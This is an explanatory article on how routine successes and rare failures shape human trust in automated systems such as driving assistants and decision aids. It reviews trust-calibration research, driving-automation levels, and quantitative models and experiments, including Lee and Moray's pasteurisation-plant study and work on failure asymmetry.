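# How rare and unexpected events shape trust in automated systems

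## What trust in an automated system is and what counts as a rare event

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. It covers why people rely on an autopilot, a decision aid or an AI model, why they sometimes refuse to, and how their attitude changes as they watch the system work. A system good enough to sell works most of the time, so a regular user sees a long run of uneventful successes with an occasional surprise. Researchers disagree about how much these surprises affect trust.

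Suppose a driver commutes in a car with an assistant that controls its lane position and speed. The assistant works without trouble on a hundred trips. On the next trip, it follows an old lane marking through roadworks and steers toward the barrier, and she pulls the wheel back. What should she believe about the assistant now?

Suppose a driver's assistant has worked on 100 of 101 trips, about 99%, and its one failure was in roadworks. The overall count gives her little reason to change her opinion of it. But if none of the earlier trips passed through roadworks, its record there is one failure in one trip, and the hundred good trips give her little reason to expect better next time. She has no new evidence about how it performs on clear motorway. She may also wonder how many smaller mistakes she missed on mornings when she was fiddling with the radio. How much she should trust the assistant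 depends on why it failed, which she usually can't know. Most experiments on trust study what people in her position actually come to believe, rather than what they should believe.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on automated driving mostly use the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), where trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or a person. Uncertainty and vulnerability are essential because someone who knows exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing if it goes wrong, does not need to trust it.

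Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as leaving the system on, accepting its advice or checking it less. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, using a model from social psychology. In this model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who fully trusts a controller may still run the plant by hand because there is no time to switch the controller on.

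Reliability is the share of occasions on which the system performs correctly, either overall or in one type of situation. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and that reliability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) expresses these ideas as probabilities. If R is the chance that the system does a task correctly and T is the user's estimate of that chance, overtrust is T > R and undertrust is T < R. If S is the user's estimate of her own chance of success by hand, she relies on the system when T > S. Two people who both put the system at 80% will therefore behave differently if one rates herself at 70% and the other at 90%. This is why a person's behaviour is weak evidence of her trust unless the researcher also knows how good she thinks she is at the task. Reducing trust to one number leaves out a good deal, including the emotional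 response that Lee and See consider central to it.

Overtrust and undertrust both do harm. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overtrust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for hours until it ran aground. Their example of undertrust comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces, in which some paper mill operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. One operator recalled judging a boiler by its sound and a fire by its colour, and felt uncomfortable away from them. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes similar problems with AI models, where users who overestimate a system may stop watching it closely and users who underestimate it may disregard valid outputs.

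A person can also be right about a system on average but wrong about it in the situations that matter. The commuter's assistant might cope with nearly every stretch of clear motorway but only half of all roadworks. If she expects it to cope 99% of the time everywhere, her estimate may be accurate overall, but she badly overtrusts the car at roadworks. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole.

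### Where trust comes from before and during use

The driver had some trust in the assistant before she first switched it on. Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's standing tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as the overtaking manoeuvre, the rain and the driver's confidence in her own driving. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. People form the initial part of it from manuals, the press and acquaintances, and the dynamic part during use.

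Rare events mostly affect the dynamic part of trust, though the layers are hard to separate. If the driver trusts the assistant less after the roadworks, her learned trust in it may have dropped, or only her situational trust at roadworks. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers interpret the two terms differently or use them interchangeably. They prefer a simpler distinction between the expectations a driver has before using the car and the calibration of trust that follows from using it.

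Lee and See describe trust and use as a closed loop. Trust affects how much a person uses a system and how closely she watches it, and what she sees the system do during use changes her trust. Trust can get stuck at a low or high level. People who distrust a system tend to leave it off, so they never find out that it works. People who trust it highly may check it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

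Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow large. An operator who trusts the automation just enough to use it sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier operator stays with manual control and grows warier still. The size of this effect depends partly on whether operators can observe the automation without relying on it. Someone who ignores the suggestions of software that marks possible targets on a screen can still see them, but an operator running a pump manually can't see how well its automatic controller would perform.

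People may keep over-relying on an automated system even when they have plain evidence that it is unreliable. Okamura and Yamada had 116 people search for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the road image themselves. In bad weather the automatic inspection fell from 90% correct to 50%, while the researchers had designed the images so that people would average better than 75% by eye. A gauge on the screen displayed the drone's reliability throughout, but over-relying participants who had only the gauge did not change their behaviour. Warnings that appeared only when someone was over-relying did change people's choices. Okamura and Yamada see a dilemma in that people revise their trust in response to new evidence but often have to change their behaviour before they can get any.

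A failure can lower a user's trust only if she notices it, and the more she already trusts the system, the more likely she is to miss it.

### Who is supposed to be watching

How much a driver ought to watch depends on the car's level of automation. The standard scheme, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from the engineering society SAE, lists six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Levels 2 and 3 are the most useful for understanding experiments on trust. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person behind the wheel still counts as the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, and the human may look away, even to watch a video, but must resume control when the car issues a takeover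 request. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2022.

An SAE level describes the feature that is running and the role the driver is supposed to play, regardless of what the driver is actually doing. Someone who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver under SAE's definition.

A system limit is a condition the car cannot handle, and the car alerts the driver to it with a takeover request. A system failure is wrong behaviour without warning while the system appears to be working, such as the drift at the roadworks. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) points out that Level 3 drivers are also responsible for noticing some failures. That is hard to do while watching videos, which they are allowed to do. Drivers at the two levels also gain different experience of the system, because an attentive Level 2 driver sees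 every wobble, while a Level 3 driver watching a tablet may notice little except the takeover requests.

### Rare, unexpected, salient, harmful

The failure at the roadworks was rare, unexpected, hard to ignore and dangerous, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one of these properties for that of another.

An event counts as rare solely because it occurs in a small share of uses. It need not be a failure. If a car handles a snow-covered road where its owner expected it to fail, that is a rare success. Some situations are rare simply because few people drive through them.

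Whether an event is unexpected depends on the user's mental model, which is her picture of what the system can do, how it works and when it fails. A driver who has read that the assistant may lose the lane at roadworks will have her hands ready. Ebinger and colleagues argue that an unexpected failure damages trust by contradicting this model, because the driver no longer understands the system and people tend not to trust what they do not understand. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) used a related contrast in a simulator study. Every participant went through a takeover that the car initiated, but only some also experienced a malfunction.

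Salience is how readily a person notices and remembers an event. If the car drifts and corrects itself while the driver is reading a text message, and she doesn't notice, her trust doesn't change, even though the event is rare and would have astonished her. An event can also be salient without being rare or unexpected, such as a loud chime that sounds on every trip.

Whether an event causes harm is a separate question. Engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an event that does no damage can still be evidence about that probability. In one of Ebinger and colleagues' simulated drives, the car made slight swerves towards the lane marking. None was critical in itself, but each was a sign that a worse one could follow. The effect of an error on trust also depends on more than its size. Lee and See report from earlier experiments that a small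 fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault that was always the same. This is probably because operators can learn to work around a constant error.

These distinctions matter because researchers can easily make a failure unexpected in a laboratory but can hardly make it rare. Ebinger and colleagues had the automation swerve strongly twice, for about twenty seconds each time, during a drive of roughly fifteen minutes. Participants had no warning, so the swerves were fully unexpected. But leaving the lane twice in 33 kilometres would be frequent failure for a production car.

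### One failure against one success, and all failures against all successes

"Failures count for more than successes" is also ambiguous, and this probably causes more confusion than the other ambiguities. It can mean that a single failure affects a person's trust more than a single success does, or that all the failures together affect it more than all the successes together.

Suppose each success raises trust by one unit and each failure lowers it by b units. After 100 successes and one failure, the net change is 100 − b. If b is 20, the failure counts twenty times as much as one success, but trust still rises by 80 units because most of the change comes from routine successes. The failure outweighs all 100 successes only if b is greater than 100. With n successes and m failures, failures outweigh successes overall when b > n/m, so the rarer failures are, the larger b must be for this to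 happen.

Real trust does not change by the same amount with each event. When a user already trusts a system almost completely, one more success can raise that trust only slightly, while a failure can lower it a lot, so the order of events matters as well as their number. Even so, an experiment in which one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it is good evidence of asymmetry, but does not yet show that a few rare events shape trust more than long routine use does.

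### Five views of how experience becomes trust

There are five broad views of how experience shapes trust, and some of them are compatible. For example, a person can react strongly to the failures she has experienced and still make too little allowance for those she hasn't.

1. Trust follows the system's accumulated record, and a rare event counts only for its share of that record.
2. Failures count for more than successes, so it takes several good performances to make up for one bad one.
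3. An event's weight depends on what it reveals, so a failure that overturns the user's mental model matters a great deal and one she already understood matters little.
4. The range of situations matters more than hours of use, which is the position of Walker and colleagues, who add that rare, unexpected situations may have a stronger and more lasting effect than frequent ones.
5. Rare failures count for too little, because most users go a long time without meeting one and check the system less and less.

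## The view that trust follows the system's accumulated record

On the first of the five views, a user's trust is roughly a tally of what she has seen the system do. If this is right, how much a driver trusts her driving assistant can be predicted from how long she has used it and how well it has worked, and a single alarming event matters little.

In the simplest version of this view, the user estimates the system's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of successes so far and f is the number of failures. The added 1 and 2 represent an open mind by setting the estimate at one half before any use. After 100 good trips, the commuter's estimate is 101/102, or 99.0%. The failure at the roadworks lowers it to 101/103, or 98.1%. If the car had failed on her second trip instead, after a single success, her estimate would have dropped from 67% to 50%. A failure lowers trust less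 after a long good record because each new event is a smaller share of the total.

This formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a model in which trust at any moment also follows a Beta distribution, but failures can weigh more than successes.

Lee and See discuss a similar idea from research on organisations, that people estimate the probabilities of various outcomes from their accumulated dealings with someone. They think it is a useful account of how much trust would be reasonable, but doubt that it describes how trust develops, because people seldom calculate in this way and because trust is partly a feeling. A defender of the view can reply that a feeling would track the record well enough without any calculation if it grew a little with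 each success and shrank a little with each failure. Trust does track the record at a coarse level. Yang and colleagues note that earlier experiments consistently found higher trust at the end of a session when the automation was more reliable.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic experiment on how trust changes from one use to the next. Participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. They controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. Each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that made a pump respond inaccurately. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell a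 long way after each fault.

Lee and Moray first fitted an ordinary regression, which related trust to the plant's performance and to the presence of a fault. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, this regression had no memory, so it could not represent trust that was still low because of yesterday's fault. Lee and Moray therefore built a time-series model, in which trust after one trial depends partly on the trial before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, reprint the fitted numbers. With the products multiplied out and the noise term included, the equation is:

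T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is the operator's trust after trial t, from 1 to 10, and T(t−1) is her trust after the previous trial.
- P(t) is the plant's performance on trial t, as a percentage of the best possible, and P(t−1) is its performance on the previous trial.
- F(t) is the size of the fault on trial t. Lee and Moray coded average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in the pump's response as 1, 2, 3 and 4. With no fault, F is 0.
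- F(t−1) is the size of the fault on the previous trial.
- a(t) is random noise, which covers whatever the other terms leave out.

The first coefficient means that 57% of the previous level of trust carries over. Each extra percentage point of performance adds 0.062 points of trust, and each step up in fault size removes 0.74 points, so one step lowers trust about as much as a 12-percentage-point drop in performance.

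The positive F(t−1) term reduces how much of the trust lost after a fault carries over to the next trial. A fault of size 1 lowers trust by 0.74 at once. On the next trial, 57% of that loss, or 0.42, would carry over, but the F(t−1) term offsets 0.30 of it. The remaining loss of 0.13, about a sixth of the original drop, then shrinks by 43% on every further trial. The small negative P(t−1) term corrects the carry-over from performance in the same way.

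Suppose the plant runs steadily at 80% with no faults, and trust settles at about 9.1. A pump then develops the largest fault for one trial, performance dips to 60%, and trust falls to 4.9. If the plant then returns to normal, trust recovers to 8.2, 8.6 and 8.8 over the next three trials. This fits John Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis on a simulated pasteurisation plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which describes the effects of faults as spreading over several trials. Repeated faults also lower trust more than a single fault does, as the view requires. Even with performance unchanged, the largest fault lowers trust by 3.0 points when it first appears, and would eventually hold it about 4.1 points down if it continued on every trial.

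### How far back the record reaches

Lee and Moray's equation is good evidence that trust follows performance, but much weaker evidence that a long record matters, because the effect of earlier trials fades quickly. Only 6% of the original level of trust carries over after five trials, and less than half a percent after ten. An operator whose trust starts at 5 in the steady plant reaches 8.9 after five good trials, and the next 45 together add only about a quarter of a point.

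The equation also treats a late failure differently than a simple count does. In a count, a failure after 5 successes lowers the estimate by 11 percentage points, while a failure after 50 lowers it by only 2. In Lee and Moray's equation, the largest fault removes 3 points in both cases, plus whatever the loss of performance takes away, so a long run of good trials gives no protection. This is partly because the equation adds its terms together. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model neither explains nor tests why trust should be a sum. They also doubt that it applies outside the experiment, since someone would first have to define performance and faults for each new system.

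Raeth and Reising report, from correspondence with Moray, that Lee and Moray tried adding information from two or three trials earlier, but it did not improve their model's fit. Earlier trials still have some influence because trust carries over from one trial to the next, but operators apparently made no separate use of them.

These operators were beginners, and people with years of experience might remember more. Raeth and Reising assumed so when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots. They gave a simulated experienced pilot a memory that faded slowly and a simulated inexperienced pilot one that faded fast. In a mission with seven faults, the experienced pilot's trust fell to 19% of its maximum and the inexperienced pilot's to 14%, but the experienced pilot's trust took about 17 minutes longer to return to 90%. No real pilots took part, so the simulation shows only what a longer memory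 would imply. Each failure would reduce trust less, but trust would recover more slowly because failures would stay in the record as long as successes.

Trust measured in this way also helps predict what operators do. In a later experiment in John Lee's thesis, a time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers.

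### Repeating Muir and Moray's experiments

The record view would be stronger than the drops on trials 26 and 40 suggest if single failures had only small effects. Some evidence that their effects are small comes from attempts to repeat another well-known study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, which Muir and Moray published in 1996. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and ran the process by hand when they distrusted it. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they watched it.

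To study what trust consists of at different stages, Muir and Moray separated predictability (whether the machine behaves consistently), dependability (whether the operator can count on it) and faith (whether she believes it will cope with situations she has not yet seen). Muir had expected trust to begin with predictability and end with faith, but they found the reverse, with faith most important early on. This is a difficulty for the record view, because an operator who starts from faith trusts the machine before it has much of a record. Lee and See suggest that the operators got this early faith from a written description of what the automation was for.

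Later studies did not reproduce the order. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated Muir and Moray's tasks on a newly programmed simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant, first with 12 male students and then with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found that faith was not the best predictor. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists their attempt as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*.

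Jieun Lee concluded that failures and their type can have relatively little effect on trust in process control. Trust grew as people used the machine, and error-free operation after a fault could repair the lost trust. This is close to what the record view predicts. But twelve students are a small sample, and a faulty pump in a simulated dairy puts nobody at risk. Lee also ran a driving experiment, and concluded from the series of experiments that users pay more attention to whether a failure carries a critical risk than to its type. A steering error beside a barrier may therefore affect trust quite differently from a faulty pump.

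### Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

The best support for this view comes from studies on real roads. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Fifteen drivers who had never used it read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose steeply at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, when they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours. It stayed at that fairly high level for the remaining drives.

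Beggiato and colleagues found that trust followed the power law of learning. Psychologists use this law to describe practice at a skill, where the time someone needs for a task falls quickly over the first attempts and ever more slowly after that. For trust, the corresponding quantity is the gap between the present level and the level at which trust will eventually settle. If G(1) is the gap after the first drive, the gap after n drives is

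G(n) = G(1) × n^(−b)

where b is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Every doubling of experience shrinks the gap by the same factor. Take b = 1 as an easy example (it is not the value from the study). The gap is then a half of its original size after two drives, a fifth after five and a tenth after ten. Drives two to five close 80% of the gap, and drives six to ten close only another 10%. By the hundred-and-first drive, one more trip closes about a ten-thousandth of it.

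The law supports the idea that experience builds trust, but it also implies that most experience adds little, since an hour in the first week builds far more trust than an hour in the second year. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same road study, adds that most of the learning happened during the first drive. After the fifth drive, almost any further change in trust would have to come from something unusual.

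The reason trust levelled off after the fifth drive is also unclear. All ten drives used the same route, so drivers met fewer new situations as their hours with the system increased. Their trust may have levelled off because they had spent enough time with the system, or because they were encountering too little that was new to change it.

The drivers had read in the manual about conditions the system could not handle, but Beggiato and colleagues found that limits the drivers never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. This is what one would expect if people trust what they have seen and gradually forget what they have only read. It is also a reason to worry about trust that follows the system's record, because a driver whose route never includes a particular hazard ends up with a system that has a clean record, high trust in it, and a poorer memory of the warning. The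 researchers recommend that cars periodically remind drivers of such limits.

More exposure can improve understanding too, at least for a while. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in mental models of ADAS*, drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control kept improving from the first session to the fourth, even in the group that encountered only routine events. But better understanding does not necessarily increase trust, because a driver who learns where the system fails may reasonably trust it less there.

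### What one good drive can do

In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) tested how quickly trust can grow in a car that takes over the driving completely. They used Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system, in ordinary commuter traffic on a German motorway. The system worked at up to 60 km/h, outside roadworks, and with another vehicle in front. Thirty people with no experience of Level 3 driving watched a two-minute video about it, then rated their trust before and after a drive. On average, they switched the system on a little more than five times, and it stayed active for 3.2 minutes.

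Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and mistrust, which the questionnaire measures separately, fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The rise in trust was nearly 60% of the maximum possible increase. Participants also came to see watching the road as less important, rating the importance of their eyes for controlling the car at 6.23 before the drive and 5.23 after it.

This result is consistent with the record view. Someone with almost no evidence should learn most from the first piece of it, and the power law is steepest at the beginning. The participants also expected to trust the car more with regular use. Nine of them felt unable to turn away from the driving but assumed they could after more time with the car.

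The size of the jump is harder to explain. Five uses without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, since by the usual 95% standard they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% per use. The drivers could also watch the car brake, follow and keep its lane for minutes at a time, but even a quarter of an hour of good behaviour in slow traffic reveals little about rare failures. Their ratings of how safe the car was rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which was not statistically significant. They may have trusted the car more mainly because it was easy to use and drove smoothly, and perhaps because they assumed that a car on public sale must be safe.

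On balance, the study supports the idea that direct experience builds trust, but undermines the idea that trust depends mainly on the amount of experience. Its evidence is limited because no comparison group spent the same time in the car without Drive Pilot, and the participants already liked technology and tended to trust it. The extra trust was also not always well placed. After using the Level 3 system, some participants took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 mode until the car warned them. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers overestimated the car or had lost track of which mode it was in.

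### When more use brings less trust

A record of mostly good performance does not always raise trust. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* also describes a simulator experiment in which 51 people drove the same stretch of motorway three times with an identical adaptive cruise control. Trust grew steadily among those who had read a correct description of the system, but fell steadily and did not recover among those whose description left out its problems. Since both groups used the same system on the same road, its record of successes and failures cannot by itself explain why their trust moved in opposite directions. The record could still play a part if people judge the system against their expectations, but then the view must also account for those expectations.

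Researchers at the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University gave people an automated aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, and kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. If the improvement was steady, the aid's overall record climbed from 50% to about 75%, and its recent record was better still, so trust should have risen under either a simple count or Lee and Moray's fading memory.

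The researchers suggest that participants learned early on to prefer their own judgement and then stopped checking what the aid recommended. Nobody told them how well the aid was doing, so they could easily miss the improvement. The record view could therefore still be right, because people can only add up the performance they notice. But it becomes less useful for predicting trust, since the prediction would depend on what each user had noticed as well as how the system had performed. Repeating the experiment with feedback after every trial would be a fairer test. If trust still fell while people watched the aid get better, it would be hard to argue that their trust followed its record.

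## The view that failures count for more than successes

Many researchers think one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it, whereas a plain count would give them equal weight. If they are right, the commuter may trust her assistant less than its overall record warrants.

### The asymmetry principle

An early version of this idea comes from research on public attitudes to hazardous technology. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that public conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of ignorance or irrationality, and that social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust make them worse. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, report that in Slovic's work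 on nuclear energy, bad events had a much greater effect on self-reported trust than good ones. They found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

People's existing beliefs complicate these results. Someone who distrusts modified food may believe bad news about it and dismiss good news because only the bad news fits her opinion. Bad news would then affect her trust much more than good news, while a firm supporter might show little or no such difference. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, which gave evidence that the effect of news depended on people's initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

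These surveys also concern trust in institutions, which people mostly know through the news. Good and bad news are hard to match in size. A serious accident, for example, is a bigger event than a clean safety inspection, so a stronger reaction to the accident is weak evidence that failures count for more. Experiments with automated aids allow a fairer comparison, because the same aid can get the same kind of task right one time and wrong the next.

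### Two feedback loops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the growth and loss of trust as two feedback loops. In the positive loop, good advice raises the user's trust, and she puts less effort into checking it. If nothing goes wrong, which is likely with a reliable aid, she learns that checking was unnecessary and checks even less. In the negative loop, a failure lowers her trust and makes her check more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger, partly because of Lee and Moray's results with faulty pumps.

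To test this, they had 88 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis first by opening the relevant readings. For two groups, the aid diagnosed 20 faults correctly over two hours and then made a wrong diagnosis at the end. For one of these groups, it had also made a wrong diagnosis at the beginning.

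Students without the early failure started with fairly high trust, which rose over the first three half-hour blocks. The single wrong diagnosis at the end lowered it to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, the early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust then recovered slowly but never caught up with the first group's. Manzey and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure.

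That figure is only a rough guide. Each group had 22 students, who rated their trust between blocks rather than after every diagnosis. Their trust also started high, which left more room for it to fall than to rise.

Students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and this difference persisted even as their trust recovered. Two further groups, one with an early failure and one without, worked for only half an hour. Across all four groups, 9 of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail. Of the eleven students who accepted it, five did so even though they had opened every reading they needed, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at.

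### Forty trials with a fallible aid

The students in Manzey and colleagues' study each saw one or two failures. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether failures would still count for more than successes when failures were common. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each. The participants then spent four minutes writing what they knew about some famous people, so that the memory test that followed would not be too easy.

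In each of the test's 40 trials, a participant saw two pictures and chose the one she remembered. An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and she could keep her answer or change it. The screen showed whether her final answer was correct, and she rated her trust in the aid on a sliding scale. The researchers converted each rating to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant, so it made 12, 8 or 4 mistakes. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

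The table lists the average change in trust from one trial to the next. Yang and colleagues left out two other combinations because hardly anyone produced them. One was giving up a correct answer that matched the aid's recommendation.

| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Participant's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
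| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The clearest evidence for the asymmetry comes from comparing cases that differ only in the aid's advice. When participants were right both times, good advice raised their trust by 1.2 points and bad advice lowered it by 3.7. When they were wrong both times, good advice raised it by 1.6 points and bad advice lowered it by 4.2. However, the standard deviations for bad advice were about as large as the average falls, so some people lost a lot of trust after a mistake and others hardly any.

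Trust also depended on factors unrelated to the aid's performance, such as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Yang and colleagues give the example of two patients whom a clinical computer system wrongly classes as being at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time. The other can't afford an examination and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the second patient will probably think worse of it.

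In the experiment, participants whose first answer was right lost 5.0 points of trust when they followed the aid's bad advice and switched to a wrong answer, but only 3.7 when they ignored it. Yang and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias. If the same is true of driving, a commuter who pulls the wheel back in time should lose less trust than one who hits the barrier, even though the assistant steered equally badly. But the participants chose whether to follow the advice, which could also explain the difference. Those who ignored it may have been surer of their memory, or may already have suspected that the aid was wrong, and so been less disappointed.

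When the aid gave good advice, the outcome did not significantly affect trust. It rose by 1.9 points when participants took the advice and got the answer right, and by 1.6 when they rejected it and got the answer wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid less credit than it deserves for saving them from a wrong answer.

The other influence was the contrast effect, in which something a person has just seen, or sees at the same time, affects her judgement. For example, an average job candidate looks better after two poor ones. Here, the contrast was with the participant's own first answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points if she had first answered wrongly and then changed her mind, but by only 1.2 if she had been right all along. The evidence of the same effect for bad advice was weaker. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when her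 first answer had been right and by 4.2 when it had been wrong. A driving assistant may therefore lose more of its owner's trust by failing at something she finds easy than at something she finds hard.

### How many successes one failure cancels

The average of the three rises in the table is about 1.6 points, and the average of the three falls is 4.3. One failure therefore cancels almost three successes. Trust holds level when the rises and falls balance. If r is the aid's reliability, this happens when

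1.57 × r = 4.3 × (1 − r)

which gives r = 73%. Below this reliability trust should drift down, and above it trust should drift up. The exact break-even point depends on how often each combination occurred. If most successes were of the kind that raised trust by only 1.2 points, it would be closer to 78%.

The same averages give a rough prediction of how trust should change over 40 trials, which can be compared with the trust participants reported at the end.

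| Aid's reliability | Total gain from successes | Total loss from failures | Predicted net change | Reported trust after the last trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44 | 52 | −8 | 56.6 |
| 80% | 50 | 34 | +16 | 73.8 |
| 90% | 56 | 17 | +39 | 81.6 |

The calculation ranks the aids in the right order, so the overall record still matters even though failures count for more. Yang and colleagues found that an aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of the individual rises and falls in trust. People ended up trusting less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often. The calculation is less accurate at the top of the scale, where it puts trust in the 90% aid about 23 points above trust in the 80% aid. The actual difference was 8 points, probably because trust has less room to rise as it approaches 100.

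With the 90% aid, each failure had nearly three times the effect of a success, yet the successes together added more than three times as much trust as the failures removed. Even if a failure cancelled 20 successes, as Manzey and colleagues estimated, gains and losses in trust would balance at a reliability of 20/21, or about 95%, and the commuter's assistant has worked on 99% of its trips. Both experiments found that a failure affects trust more than a success does, but neither found a difference large enough for a failure that rare to outweigh the successes.

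### A count that gives failures extra weight

Adding and subtracting fixed amounts eventually pushes trust above 100% or below zero. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid this by using a weighted form of the simple count. Predicted trust is again the average of a Beta distribution:

T = (α + w_s × s) / (α + w_s × s + β + w_f × f)

- T is the predicted trust, from 0 to 1.
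- s and f are the numbers of successes and failures so far.
- w_s and w_f are the weights the user gives to one success and one failure.
- α and β represent the favourable and unfavourable attitudes she brings to the system before using it.

If all four constants equal 1, this is the plain count, (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). On the view that failures count for more, w_f is larger than w_s. Guo and Yang use weights of 50 and 20 in one illustration, so a ratio of 2.5 is a convenient example.

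Suppose the commuter starts with an open mind and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 2.5. After 100 good trips, her trust is 99.0%, the same as in the plain count. The failure at the roadworks lowers it to 96.7%, compared with 98.1% in the plain count. She then needs about 250 more good trips to get back to 99.0%, instead of about 100.

The number of successes needed to undo one failure depends heavily on how much she trusted the system beforehand. In this model it is

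(w_f / w_s) × T / (1 − T)

where T is her trust just before the failure. At a ratio of 2.5, a person whose trust is 50% needs two or three successes, and a person whose trust is 90% needs 22 or 23. There is no fixed exchange rate between failures and successes, so Manzey and colleagues' estimate of 20 does not necessarily conflict with the figure of three from the memory test. Even with equal weights, someone at 90% needs nine successes to undo one failure. Finding that trust falls further than it rises is therefore not enough to prove that a user gives failures extra weight, let alone that she is biased.

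The extra weight does have one lasting consequence. After very long use, predicted trust settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

where r is the system's reliability. With equal weights this is simply r, so trust ends up perfectly calibrated. With a ratio of 2.5, trust in a 90% reliable system settles at 78%, which is permanent undertrust. But trust in a 99% reliable system settles at 97.5%, and the gap keeps shrinking as failures become rarer. Extra weight on failures distorts trust most in mediocre systems and matters little in very reliable ones.

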